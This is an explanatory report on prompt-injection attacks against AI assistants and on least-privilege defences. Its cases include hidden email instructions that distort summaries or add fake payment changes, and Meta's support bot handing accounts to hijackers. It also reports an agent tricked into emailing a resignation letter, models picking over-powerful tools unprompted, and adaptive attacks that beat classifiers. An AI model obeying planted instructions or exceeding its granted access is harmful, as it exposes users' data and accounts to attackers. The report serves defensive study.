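Meta launched its AI support assistant in December 2025. Users could use it at any hour to report scams, find out why Meta had removed a post, or reset a password, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). Hackers abused the password reset to hijack Instagram accounts.

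Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska dated 5 June 2026, describes the failure. People locked out of Instagram could ask Meta to email them a password reset link. Meta's system was supposed to reject the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account, but a bug made it send the link to the address they gave. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

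Meta mentions only the link, but journalists described a more powerful assistant. MacRumors reports that it changed the email address on an account, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it would add an address as part of the reset. In each version a stranger gets a working password, but a changed address would also let the stranger reset the password again later, even after the owner had recovered the account.

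Meta also wrote that the assistant "worked properly" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". This conflicts with the many reports that hackers tricked the assistant. If Meta is right, they didn't need to trick it, because a plain request with the wrong address would have produced the link. But Meta's defence covers only the assistant, and the system it was part of still gave strangers accounts that the assistant was supposed to return to their owners.

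This was another confused deputy. The assistant could start a reset for any account, and nothing checked whether the hacker had a right to one. Keeping the user's words apart from outside content would not have helped, because the hacker was the user. Program code can compare two email addresses without error, so this check shouldn't depend on a model's judgement or on how convincing the person in the chat is.

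Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that the assistant also considered the location of the person asking as evidence of identity, and that hackers made their connections appear to come from the account owner's area. Meta has not confirmed this. Location would be weak proof in any case, especially for public figures, whose whereabouts are often known.

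The abuse began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's description of the notice Meta filed in Maine. The notice lists 20,225 people as affected. Meta's explanation makes this figure a maximum, although this week in security presents it as a minimum. SecurityWeek reports that Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication, and had probably been entered by a hacker. Some of those logins may have been by the accounts' owners.

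Most victims were presumably ordinary users, but the press noticed the famous ones. Hackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth in any of the hacked accounts, but Meta does not know what they read.

Meta turned the assistant off on the day it discovered the abuse, cancelled the reset links already sent and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity. It promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back, and to look for similar faults in its other recovery systems. According to Krebs on Security, word of the method began to spread on Telegram that day. Meta had apparently missed the abuse for six weeks, although its systems were sending reset links to addresses that had no connection with the accounts. An automatic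 count of such links could have revealed the problem much sooner.

### Hidden instructions in real emails and web pages

There is much less evidence that criminals use indirect prompt injection. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims at a handful. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it had no reason to understate the number.

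On 7 October 2026 the email-security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both the reader and the reader's assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample looked like internal mail and had passed filters that judge a sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected to make it hard for filters to inspect, and the message included the password. The message also contained hidden instructions for the assistant to describe the email as genuine or urgent in its summary, which might persuade someone who had ignored the email to open it.

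The attack needs only a misleading summary. Barracuda also found an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task, changing a supplier's payment details, to its summary. Barracuda recommends that companies remove hidden text before an assistant reads a message, and that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. The approval would work even if the assistant had been fooled, provided the person checks with the supplier instead of relying on the summary.

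Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Counting every email with hidden text as a prompt injection would give far too high a number, because phishing emails also use hidden text to confuse spam filters. Cyber Daily reports that in July Barracuda had described phishing emails with invisible stories and project notes, added to dilute suspicious words.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections on public web pages. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages a month. Software first selected pages with phrases typical of known injections. Gemini then judged whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections as examples.

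Much of the rest was not criminal either. Some site owners told AI tools to change their tone as a joke, to add context to a summary, to recommend the owner's business or to stay away. One lured AI tools to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few injections meant to steal data, and the one it gave as an example was a site owner's experiment. Other injections told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

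Between November 2025 and February 2026 the malicious category grew by 32%, a pace that would triple it in a year. But Google gave no totals, and if the category started small, a few copied pranks could explain the growth. A similar study by the security company Forcepoint, like Google's, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. It did find the same injection templates on several sites, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

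### Who would notice a theft

Google's search covered public web pages but left out most social media. It could not reach emails, calendar invitations or shared documents, which carried many of the attacks on Gemini and Copilot. It also started from known phrases, so it would probably have missed text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. Barracuda can see email, but it also has difficulty detecting instructions that look like ordinary business.

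Even a perfect search for malicious instructions would find only attempted attacks. To learn whether an assistant obeyed one and sent data out, investigators have to examine what the assistant did. In the Drift theft, Salesforce kept logs that each customer could examine, and these still held enough evidence of the theft after the thieves deleted their export job. Victims of the attack on Meta's support assistant could discover that they were locked out of their accounts, and data-breach laws then required Meta to count them.

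A victim of an attack like ShadowLeak would have much less evidence of the theft, because the data leaves from the vendor's servers and the user's password still works. If each such theft had a 1% chance of being reported, independently of the others, the chance that none of a hundred thefts had been reported would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The 1% is only an illustration, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that no thefts have happened.

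Another, simpler explanation for the few known victims is that criminals had easier methods than prompt injection, such as using the stolen tokens that opened hundreds of Salesforce systems in ten days. Google points out that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injections used to be difficult and often failed because AI systems could not reliably carry out the malicious actions. It expects more and better injection attacks soon, because assistants can now do more and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents.

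## Least privilege: giving an assistant only the access its task needs

The Drift thieves could do whatever the stolen tokens allowed. Similarly, an attacker who takes control of an assistant's model gains the assistant's permissions. Least privilege limits the damage in both cases. For an assistant that reads email, least privilege starts with the permission the user grants when connecting the mailbox.

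### What each Gmail permission allows

Google's documentation for the Gmail API, which outside programs use to access a mailbox, lists fourteen scopes. The table covers the five that matter most for an assistant that only summarises email. The last column describes the case where a hostile email has taken control of the model.

| Scope | What it allows | What a hijacked assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
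| Metadata | Viewing labels and headers, without the message text | Learn who writes to the user and read subject lines, some of which contain login codes |
| Read-only | Viewing messages and settings | Read the whole mailbox, including password reset links, but not send any of it by email |
| Send | Sending email for the user | Send false messages in the user's name, without being able to read the mailbox |
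| Modify | Reading, composing and sending | Email the bank's messages to the attacker, write to the user's contacts, move a security warning to the trash |
| Full | All of the above, and permanent deletion | Do the same, then erase the evidence beyond recovery |

An assistant needs only read-only access to summarize email. An attacker limited to that scope still needs another way to get the data out, such as an image in the answer or a web tool. With the modify scope, the attacker can send the data out by email. A developer might choose modify so that the assistant can archive newsletters, but the same token also lets it email anyone.

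Google tells developers to request full access only if their program has to erase mail immediately. But Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires full access for any program that uses IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older standard ways for mail programs to connect. An assistant that uses IMAP only to fetch and summarise mail can therefore also delete all the user's mail.

Google classifies read-only access to Gmail as "restricted" and requires companies that store such data on their servers to pass a security assessment. It classifies send-only access as "sensitive", a class with less strict rules. This ranking makes sense for the risk of leaks, since a mailbox may hold years of private messages. It makes less sense for the risk of fraud, because a payment request from a colleague's real address is hard to doubt.

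None of the five scopes limits access by date or sender, so a connected assistant that summarises this morning's mail holds a token that gives access to every message the user has kept. Google has a narrower permission for add-ons, which are programs that run inside Gmail. It lets an add-on view messages only while the add-on is running.

The platform can add its own limits, for example by letting the connector request only today's messages. These limits restrain a hijacked model, whose requests go through the connector, but not a thief who copies the token and contacts Gmail directly, as the Drift thieves did with Salesforce. The token's scope restricts both, so a narrow scope is worth having even if the platform's internal rules are strict.

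### Five places to narrow access

Inside the platform, developers can limit access much more precisely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege for agents at five levels: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments of each call, the data each call returns, and the authority a sub-agent receives.

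An assistant that summarises a message does not need tools that send, forward or delete mail. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding such tools until the task needs them and a trusted part of the system has recorded the necessary authorisation, such as the user's confirmation of a recipient. In the paper's controlled benchmark, this stopped every injected call to the high-risk tools the attacks targeted, and tasks that legitimately needed those tools still succeeded. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern.

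The researchers' defence collapsed when they let an injection forge the authorisation. Yair's notification attack on Gemini likewise relied on a forged consent. The platform also has to reject calls to hidden tools, because a model may request a tool that isn't on its list.

The access an assistant needs can also change during a task. If a user asks for a summary and then a reply to one message, the assistant needs the sending tool only after it has finished reading. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a system that filters the available tools at each step. Withholding the sending tool during reading prevents a hostile email from triggering it immediately, although the email's instructions may still affect the model when the tool becomes available.

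Least privilege also applies to the arguments an assistant passes to a tool. An assistant that can send email might be allowed to write to anyone, or only to the person the user is answering. Gmail's send scope cannot restrict recipients, but the platform can check the recipient before it passes the call on. It can also limit an email search to one day or one sender.

The platform can reduce what a permitted search returns. To list the morning's mail, the model may need only senders, subjects and the first few lines. The platform can also remove login codes and account numbers before the model reads anything. This helps even if every other restriction fails, since a hijacked model cannot leak text it never received. But a filter that removes too much makes the model's summaries worse.

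Some assistants also pass part of a task to a sub-agent, a separate model run that handles one job. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the assistant passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the sub-agent had inherited the read-only limit, the service would have refused the payment.

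*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to enforce such inheritance for agents that write software. The program running the agent sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the model reads any project files or tool results, so hostile text in a project file cannot raise it. When the agent delegates a subtask, it proposes which permissions the sub-agent should get, and these must fall within the ceiling.

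### Models often choose more power than they need

A model that reliably chose the least privileged tool that could do the job would need fewer of these restrictions. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models do this in 544 simulated scenarios, from databases to healthcare. In one example, a user asks about a calendar, and the model can choose a tool that reads only the calendar or broader ones that can also reach email and files.

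Each scenario offered three weaker and three more powerful tools, any one of which could complete the task, so the model did not need the extra power. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (also one of the eleven models tested) checked this, and then human reviewers did. The researchers also made the weaker tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, to see whether the model would try again, switch to another weak tool or choose a more powerful one. They counted a violation if the model used a powerful tool within five turns while a weaker one remained untried.

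Six of the eleven models violated least privilege in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open models Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest rates, at 64.9% and 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's violations came after a weaker tool had failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one weaker tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

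A person who had seen two tools fail might also use the administrator's version, but under the test's strict definition this is a violation because a third tool with limited access was available. The scenarios were also simulated, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since. Still, even the more cautious models committed some violations, and the test included no attacker.

Ordinary safety training did not stop models from using more powerful tools than their tasks needed. After one model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of using unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Another model's rate fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing weaker tools for harmless ones seem to be separate skills. Instructing models to prefer weaker tools reduced the problem,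 but helped less once tools began to fail.

Yang and colleagues then trained models to choose weaker tools and to keep trying after temporary errors. This greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily powerful tools, with almost no loss on tests of general ability, but the model still used them in 27% of scenarios.

The people who build tools for agents are often careless about permissions too. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that users add to an agent. It found that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, took actions that the user's task didn't require. Restricting the skills to their tasks cut these actions by 88.56% without preventing legitimate work.

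### Checks outside the model

Enforcement systems use ordinary program code to allow or block each tool call, regardless of what the model has read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each task a policy, a list of permitted tools with conditions on their arguments, and blocks any call the policy does not allow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and suggests changes as the work proceeds.

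In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account, so the policy has to allow more. Once the agent has looked up the account's name, the policy narrows so that the agent can message only that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this instruction fools the model that maintains the policy, the model will propose adding a tool for sending email.

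When an agent's policy is updated, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but a person must approve any change that adds them. Hostile text therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions without a person's approval, even if it has deceived both language models.

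Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests that expose agents to prompt injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo required approval.

The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. The to-do list and the attacker's email both arrived as email, and following either one required tools the first policy did not include. Progent can be set to deny all expansions, which would stop the attack but also block the user's task, or to approve all of them, which would allow both. The remaining option is to ask a person, who has to judge whether the expansion is legitimate.

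MiniScope, a 2025 framework by Zhu and colleagues, narrows the scopes themselves. It works out which scopes contain others, as Gmail's modify scope contains read-only. It then chooses a set that covers the task using an integer program, a method for finding the combination of whole items with the lowest total score. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether more than one set could be best.

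A task may have no single least-privileged scope. For example, an assistant that only has to list a user's Gmail labels could use either the labels scope, which also lets it edit them, or the metadata scope, which also exposes the headers of every message. Neither scope contains the other, so the choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about damage or privacy. A formula that scores the scopes can settle the choice only by assuming which matters more.

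Checking each call separately can also miss a dangerous sequence of allowed steps, such as reading a private file and then sending an email. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, a framework for mandatory access control, which applies fixed rules whatever the agent decides. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with its security properties. SEAgent records how information moves between them, compares each path with the rules, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

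No attack succeeded against SEAgent in its tests, including injections in retrieved documents and attempts by one agent to misuse another's authority. Agents with SEAgent completed as many tasks as unprotected ones, and in tests with several agents the delay was about the same with or without it. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates an agent's tools from one another, reduced task success by up to 34% and blocked up to 20% of legitimate actions in tasks that needed several tools.

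These are good results, but a benchmark covers only the attacks its designers included, and the rules have to be correct in advance. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents do not exceed their authority unless an attacker prompts them to. Yang and colleagues found that many models do so without an attacker, after a connection error. SEAgent's rules might still catch some of these cases, but its tests against attackers don't measure how many.

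Surapani and colleagues recommend checking access at several points because a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the outside service, which often receives only a valid credential. Gmail, for example, can enforce the read-only scope but lacks the information that the user asked about this morning.

### Permissions inherited from the employee

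Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can open far more than anyone intended, because of links that work for the whole company, sites open to all staff, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot, while helping an employee write her goals, mentions that her job ends in February, a detail from a restructuring file. But Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, which monitors AI agents for businesses, told John that his firm had seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to staff who should not have had access to it.

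Bargury explains that companies relied on the effort of searching, as well as on permissions, to protect files. An employee could perhaps have found a salary file by searching shared folders for hours, but few did. An agent with the same permissions searches quickly and keeps searching, so the effort no longer protects the file.

Inherited permissions also make outside attacks worse. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used Copilot's access to the victim's files, so a forgotten company-wide link could have exposed the restructuring plan to an attacker too. An attacker using EchoLeak would not have needed to ask about layoffs, as a curious employee would, because the email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive item available.

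Microsoft offers several ways to narrow Copilot's access. A company can start with a pilot in which Copilot reaches up to 100 popular, low-risk sites, or temporarily limit its search to sites the company specifies. It can also hide sensitive sites from Copilot and from company-wide search. These controls are quick to apply because they limit what Copilot finds without changing which files an employee can open. Old sharing links still work for anyone who has them.

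Palmer (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView, the company behind the research, sells management software for Microsoft 365, so it has an interest in the finding.

Companies can also label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from using it. In early 2026 this protection failed. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a code error, first spotted on 21 January, let Copilot Chat summarise labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, although Copilot could presumably also read incoming messages quoted in sent replies, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails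 to Copilot*. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and has not disclosed how many organisations were affected.

Microsoft told ITPro that the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is true of the users, who had written the emails themselves, but the label was meant to restrict the assistant and failed to do so. An attacker who took control of Copilot through a hostile email during those weeks could have stolen the labelled messages. Nobody has reported such an attack.

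### Tasks whose needs nobody can predict

Least privilege requires knowing what access a task needs. Ji and colleagues define excessive authority as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, but concede that this set is often unknown in advance. In Progent's to-do list example, nobody could tell which tools the task needed before reading the email.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give an example from GitHub. A user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. An older, broad type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A newer type can restrict it to reading that one project. But that token would be too narrow if the user then asked the agent to repair a failing program, which means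 changing code, or to work on another project.

One proposal is to give the agent a small permanent set of permissions and let it borrow more for a limited time. Each temporary permission uses part of a budget that refills gradually. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's access 9. The model has access to these amounts and can plan around them, while a separate component grants and revokes the temporary permissions.

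The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The main example is the trio that Willison describes: untrusted content, private data and a way to affect the outside. If an agent has a fraction φ of a forbidden combination, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 for one of the three conditions and 3 for two. With all three the multiplier would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. A condition counts for the rest of the session even after the agent returns the permission, because the private text may still be in the model's context.

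An assistant that has read the user's inbox already meets two of the conditions, so it could not send a reply in the same session. The user would have to start a new session without the email in the model's context, which would make it hard to write a good reply. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they leave open whether models would use the prices sensibly.

The objection that an assistant's needs are unpredictable is weaker for the most common tasks. Summarising mail never requires deleting it, and checking tomorrow's appointments does not require access to cloud storage. A platform can start such tasks with narrow permissions and expand permissions only for other tasks. The GitHub user could likewise have used a read-only token for the first request and granted more access for the second, though this would have meant an interruption.

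### Users who approve everything

Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. If people approve almost everything, they will usually approve a request triggered by an attacker, which removes the last safeguard in a system like Progent.

The figure doesn't prove that users approve carelessly, since approving 93% of the requests would be right if 93% were reasonable. The more important measure is how often people approve a harmful request that arrives among dozens of routine ones, which an overall approval rate doesn't show.

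Fewer, more specific approval requests should help in either case. In Progent's tests, 94% of policy changes needed no approval, so a person could give more attention to the rest. Surapani and colleagues want each request to state the action, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, and to let the user approve a narrower version. For the forwarded inbox, the user would see that the request came from an unknown sender's email, which distinguishes it from the to-do list.

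### What read-only access leaves open

EchoLeak needed no permission to send mail, because the data left through an image in the answer. Restricting tool calls does not cover this route. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for checking tool calls but not addressing attacks through the model's text output.

An assistant can also combine information it is permitted to read into something more sensitive than any single source. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts, and can infer relationships that none of the four reveals alone, even though no single permission is excessive. They regard limits on combined information as one of the main unsolved problems, partly because users want the assistant to combine information.

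Permissions can also combine across agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) considers agents that each hold modest permissions, where one can write to a place that another reads. An agent without access to private files could then influence one that has it. Parisel proposes a way to map such connections before a company deploys the agents, and illustrates it with a worked example but does not test it experimentally.

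Read-only access still limits the damage an attacker can do. A hijacked assistant with read-only access to a mailbox cannot defraud the user's contacts directly or delete the evidence, and the attacker has to find another way to get data out, which the vendor may have blocked. But read-only access only restricts what the assistant can do to the mailbox. It does not guarantee that the contents stay private.

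### Restriction or detection

Bargury doubts that companies can restrict agents well enough. In remarks to Fortune quoted by People Matters, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole, because agents work with their users' access and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data, and to focus on detecting this and responding quickly.

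He is right that a large company will never clean up every old link, although Zenity, which raised $125 million in August 2026, sells the monitoring he recommends. But his explanation also supports restricting access. If agents exploit excessive permissions more thoroughly than people do, removing those permissions matters more than it used to.

Detection also has to be faster than the theft. At Cloudflare the export took just over three minutes, and in ShadowLeak the victim's employer had nothing to monitor. A fast reaction can stop an agent from taking more, but it cannot undo an employee reading a restructuring plan or an attacker copying it.

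Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) argues that restricting access early gives a company time to set up its other controls. This suits a company with thousands of old sharing links, which can hide its personnel, legal and financial sites from Copilot in the first week, then repair the sharing settings over the following months while it monitors what Copilot retrieves from its other sites.

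Bargury calls for several layers of defence, so the disagreement is mostly about which to put first. The label flaw shows why access restrictions still need a second layer. An error in Microsoft's code made Copilot ignore a restriction that companies had set. A company that checked the labels on the messages Copilot retrieved could have discovered the fault before Microsoft announced it.

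## Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive actions

Permission checks such as Progent's apply after the model has read a hostile email and may already be following its instructions. Developers can also make the model, or a classifier in front of it, better at rejecting injected instructions. Alternatively, they can assume that some injections will fool the model, and build the assistant so that outsiders' text cannot decide which actions it takes or who receives the data.

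### Training Gemini to ignore injections

Google DeepMind trained Gemini to refuse prompt injections and published the results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation after a conversation that contains a private detail, such as a passport number. An attack succeeds only if Gemini sends that detail in an email or writes it into the event the attacker shared. The attacker does not know the detail in advance, and the same hostile text has to work across hundreds of conversations.

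Programs wrote the hostile text by testing a version and revising it based on the result. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one program found a text that worked in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers then generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks written against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When they used the programs to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one worked in 53.6% of the email conversations and 94.6% of the calendar ones. The training had covered the email function but not the calendar one, which may explain part of the difference.

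The first test used a fixed set of attacks, so it measured resistance to texts that already existed. In the second, the attacker could adapt to the defence. Real attackers can adapt too, since anyone with a Gemini account can try out a text before sending it to a victim. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

These figures are for the model alone, and Google adds other safeguards in its products. Even a simple safeguard helped. When the researchers placed a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, the best-performing attack method worked in 10.8% of the calendar conversations against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the trained Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop the assistant from sharing a private detail when the user wants it to, such as giving a passport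 number to an airline. The researchers also suspect that the warning would work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found the same gap in other people's defences. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, they retested twelve, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

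One of the defences, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded over 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

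Injection classifiers did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. The attack program received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant would not normally see. But many of the successful texts looked like routine workplace notes, as EchoLeak's email did when it got past Microsoft's classifier. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

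Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the same outside text but a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs call the same tool, the outside text probably caused the call. The automated search defeated MELON 76% of the time, and 95% once it had details of how MELON worked. It did this by finding texts that took effect only in the real run. Nassi and colleagues' proposal for Gemini compares the result with and without the outside content. It should be harder to defeat in this way because the comparison run contains no hostile text.

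### Attack rates in 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. AI companies publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figures below come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

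| Model | Company | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

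An attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the rate for 15 would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The measured rate is probably lower because every attempt fails in some situations, while an early attempt succeeds in others. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

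The choice of test matters as much. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the three models in the reverse order, with Luna the weakest. A company choosing a model based on one test could easily pick the wrong one.

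A single model's resistance to attack can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

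Willison (2026) reports that members of the public also made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running on the same model, and all of them failed. These attempts were not a random sample of what real attackers would send. If they had been, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.05%. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed, and advises against using such a system wherever an injection could cause irreversible damage.

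Even the lowest rates leave a risk for a product with many users. If the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 applied to real inboxes, an attacker who targeted 100,000 could expect to succeed in about 2,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, and their rates may be lower.

### Why OpenAI expects no final solution

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses a specially trained language model to search for new attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. The model drafts an injection, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and everything the agent would do, and the model then revises the draft. In one attack found this way, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

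OpenAI trains its agents to resist prompt injection, but compares it to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects to keep finding attacks and fixing weaknesses, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Results from its later attacking model, GPT-Red, support this view. OpenAI reports that its recent models had reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, yet models before GPT-5.6 were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red.

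OpenAI also says that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. A browser agent has to read a page to decide where to click, so an outsider's text influences its next action. An email assistant can handle many requests without letting such text influence what it does next.

### CaMeL: sending Bob his document

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, makes a plan before any component reads outside text. It extends the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern pairs a privileged language model, which can plan and call tools but never reads outside text, with a quarantined one that reads outside text but has no tools.

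Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at their last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model receives this request, along with descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter then runs the program.

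| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What a hostile line in the notes could change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes of the last meeting | Search tool | Nothing, because the search comes first |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The name |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The address |
| Fetch the document with that name | File tool | Which document arrives |
| Send the document to that address | Email tool, after a policy check | The document or the recipient, if the policy allows it |

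If someone plants text in the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot send anything. Its answer goes into a variable, a named slot in the program, which the privileged model never reads. The plan has no step for forwarding the inbox, so the interpreter doesn't forward it.

The hostile line could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Under the original Dual LLM pattern, the assistant would then follow the right plan and send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL deals with this by attaching labels, called capabilities, to every value in the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from others, so an address extracted from the notes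 counts as untrusted if the notes do.

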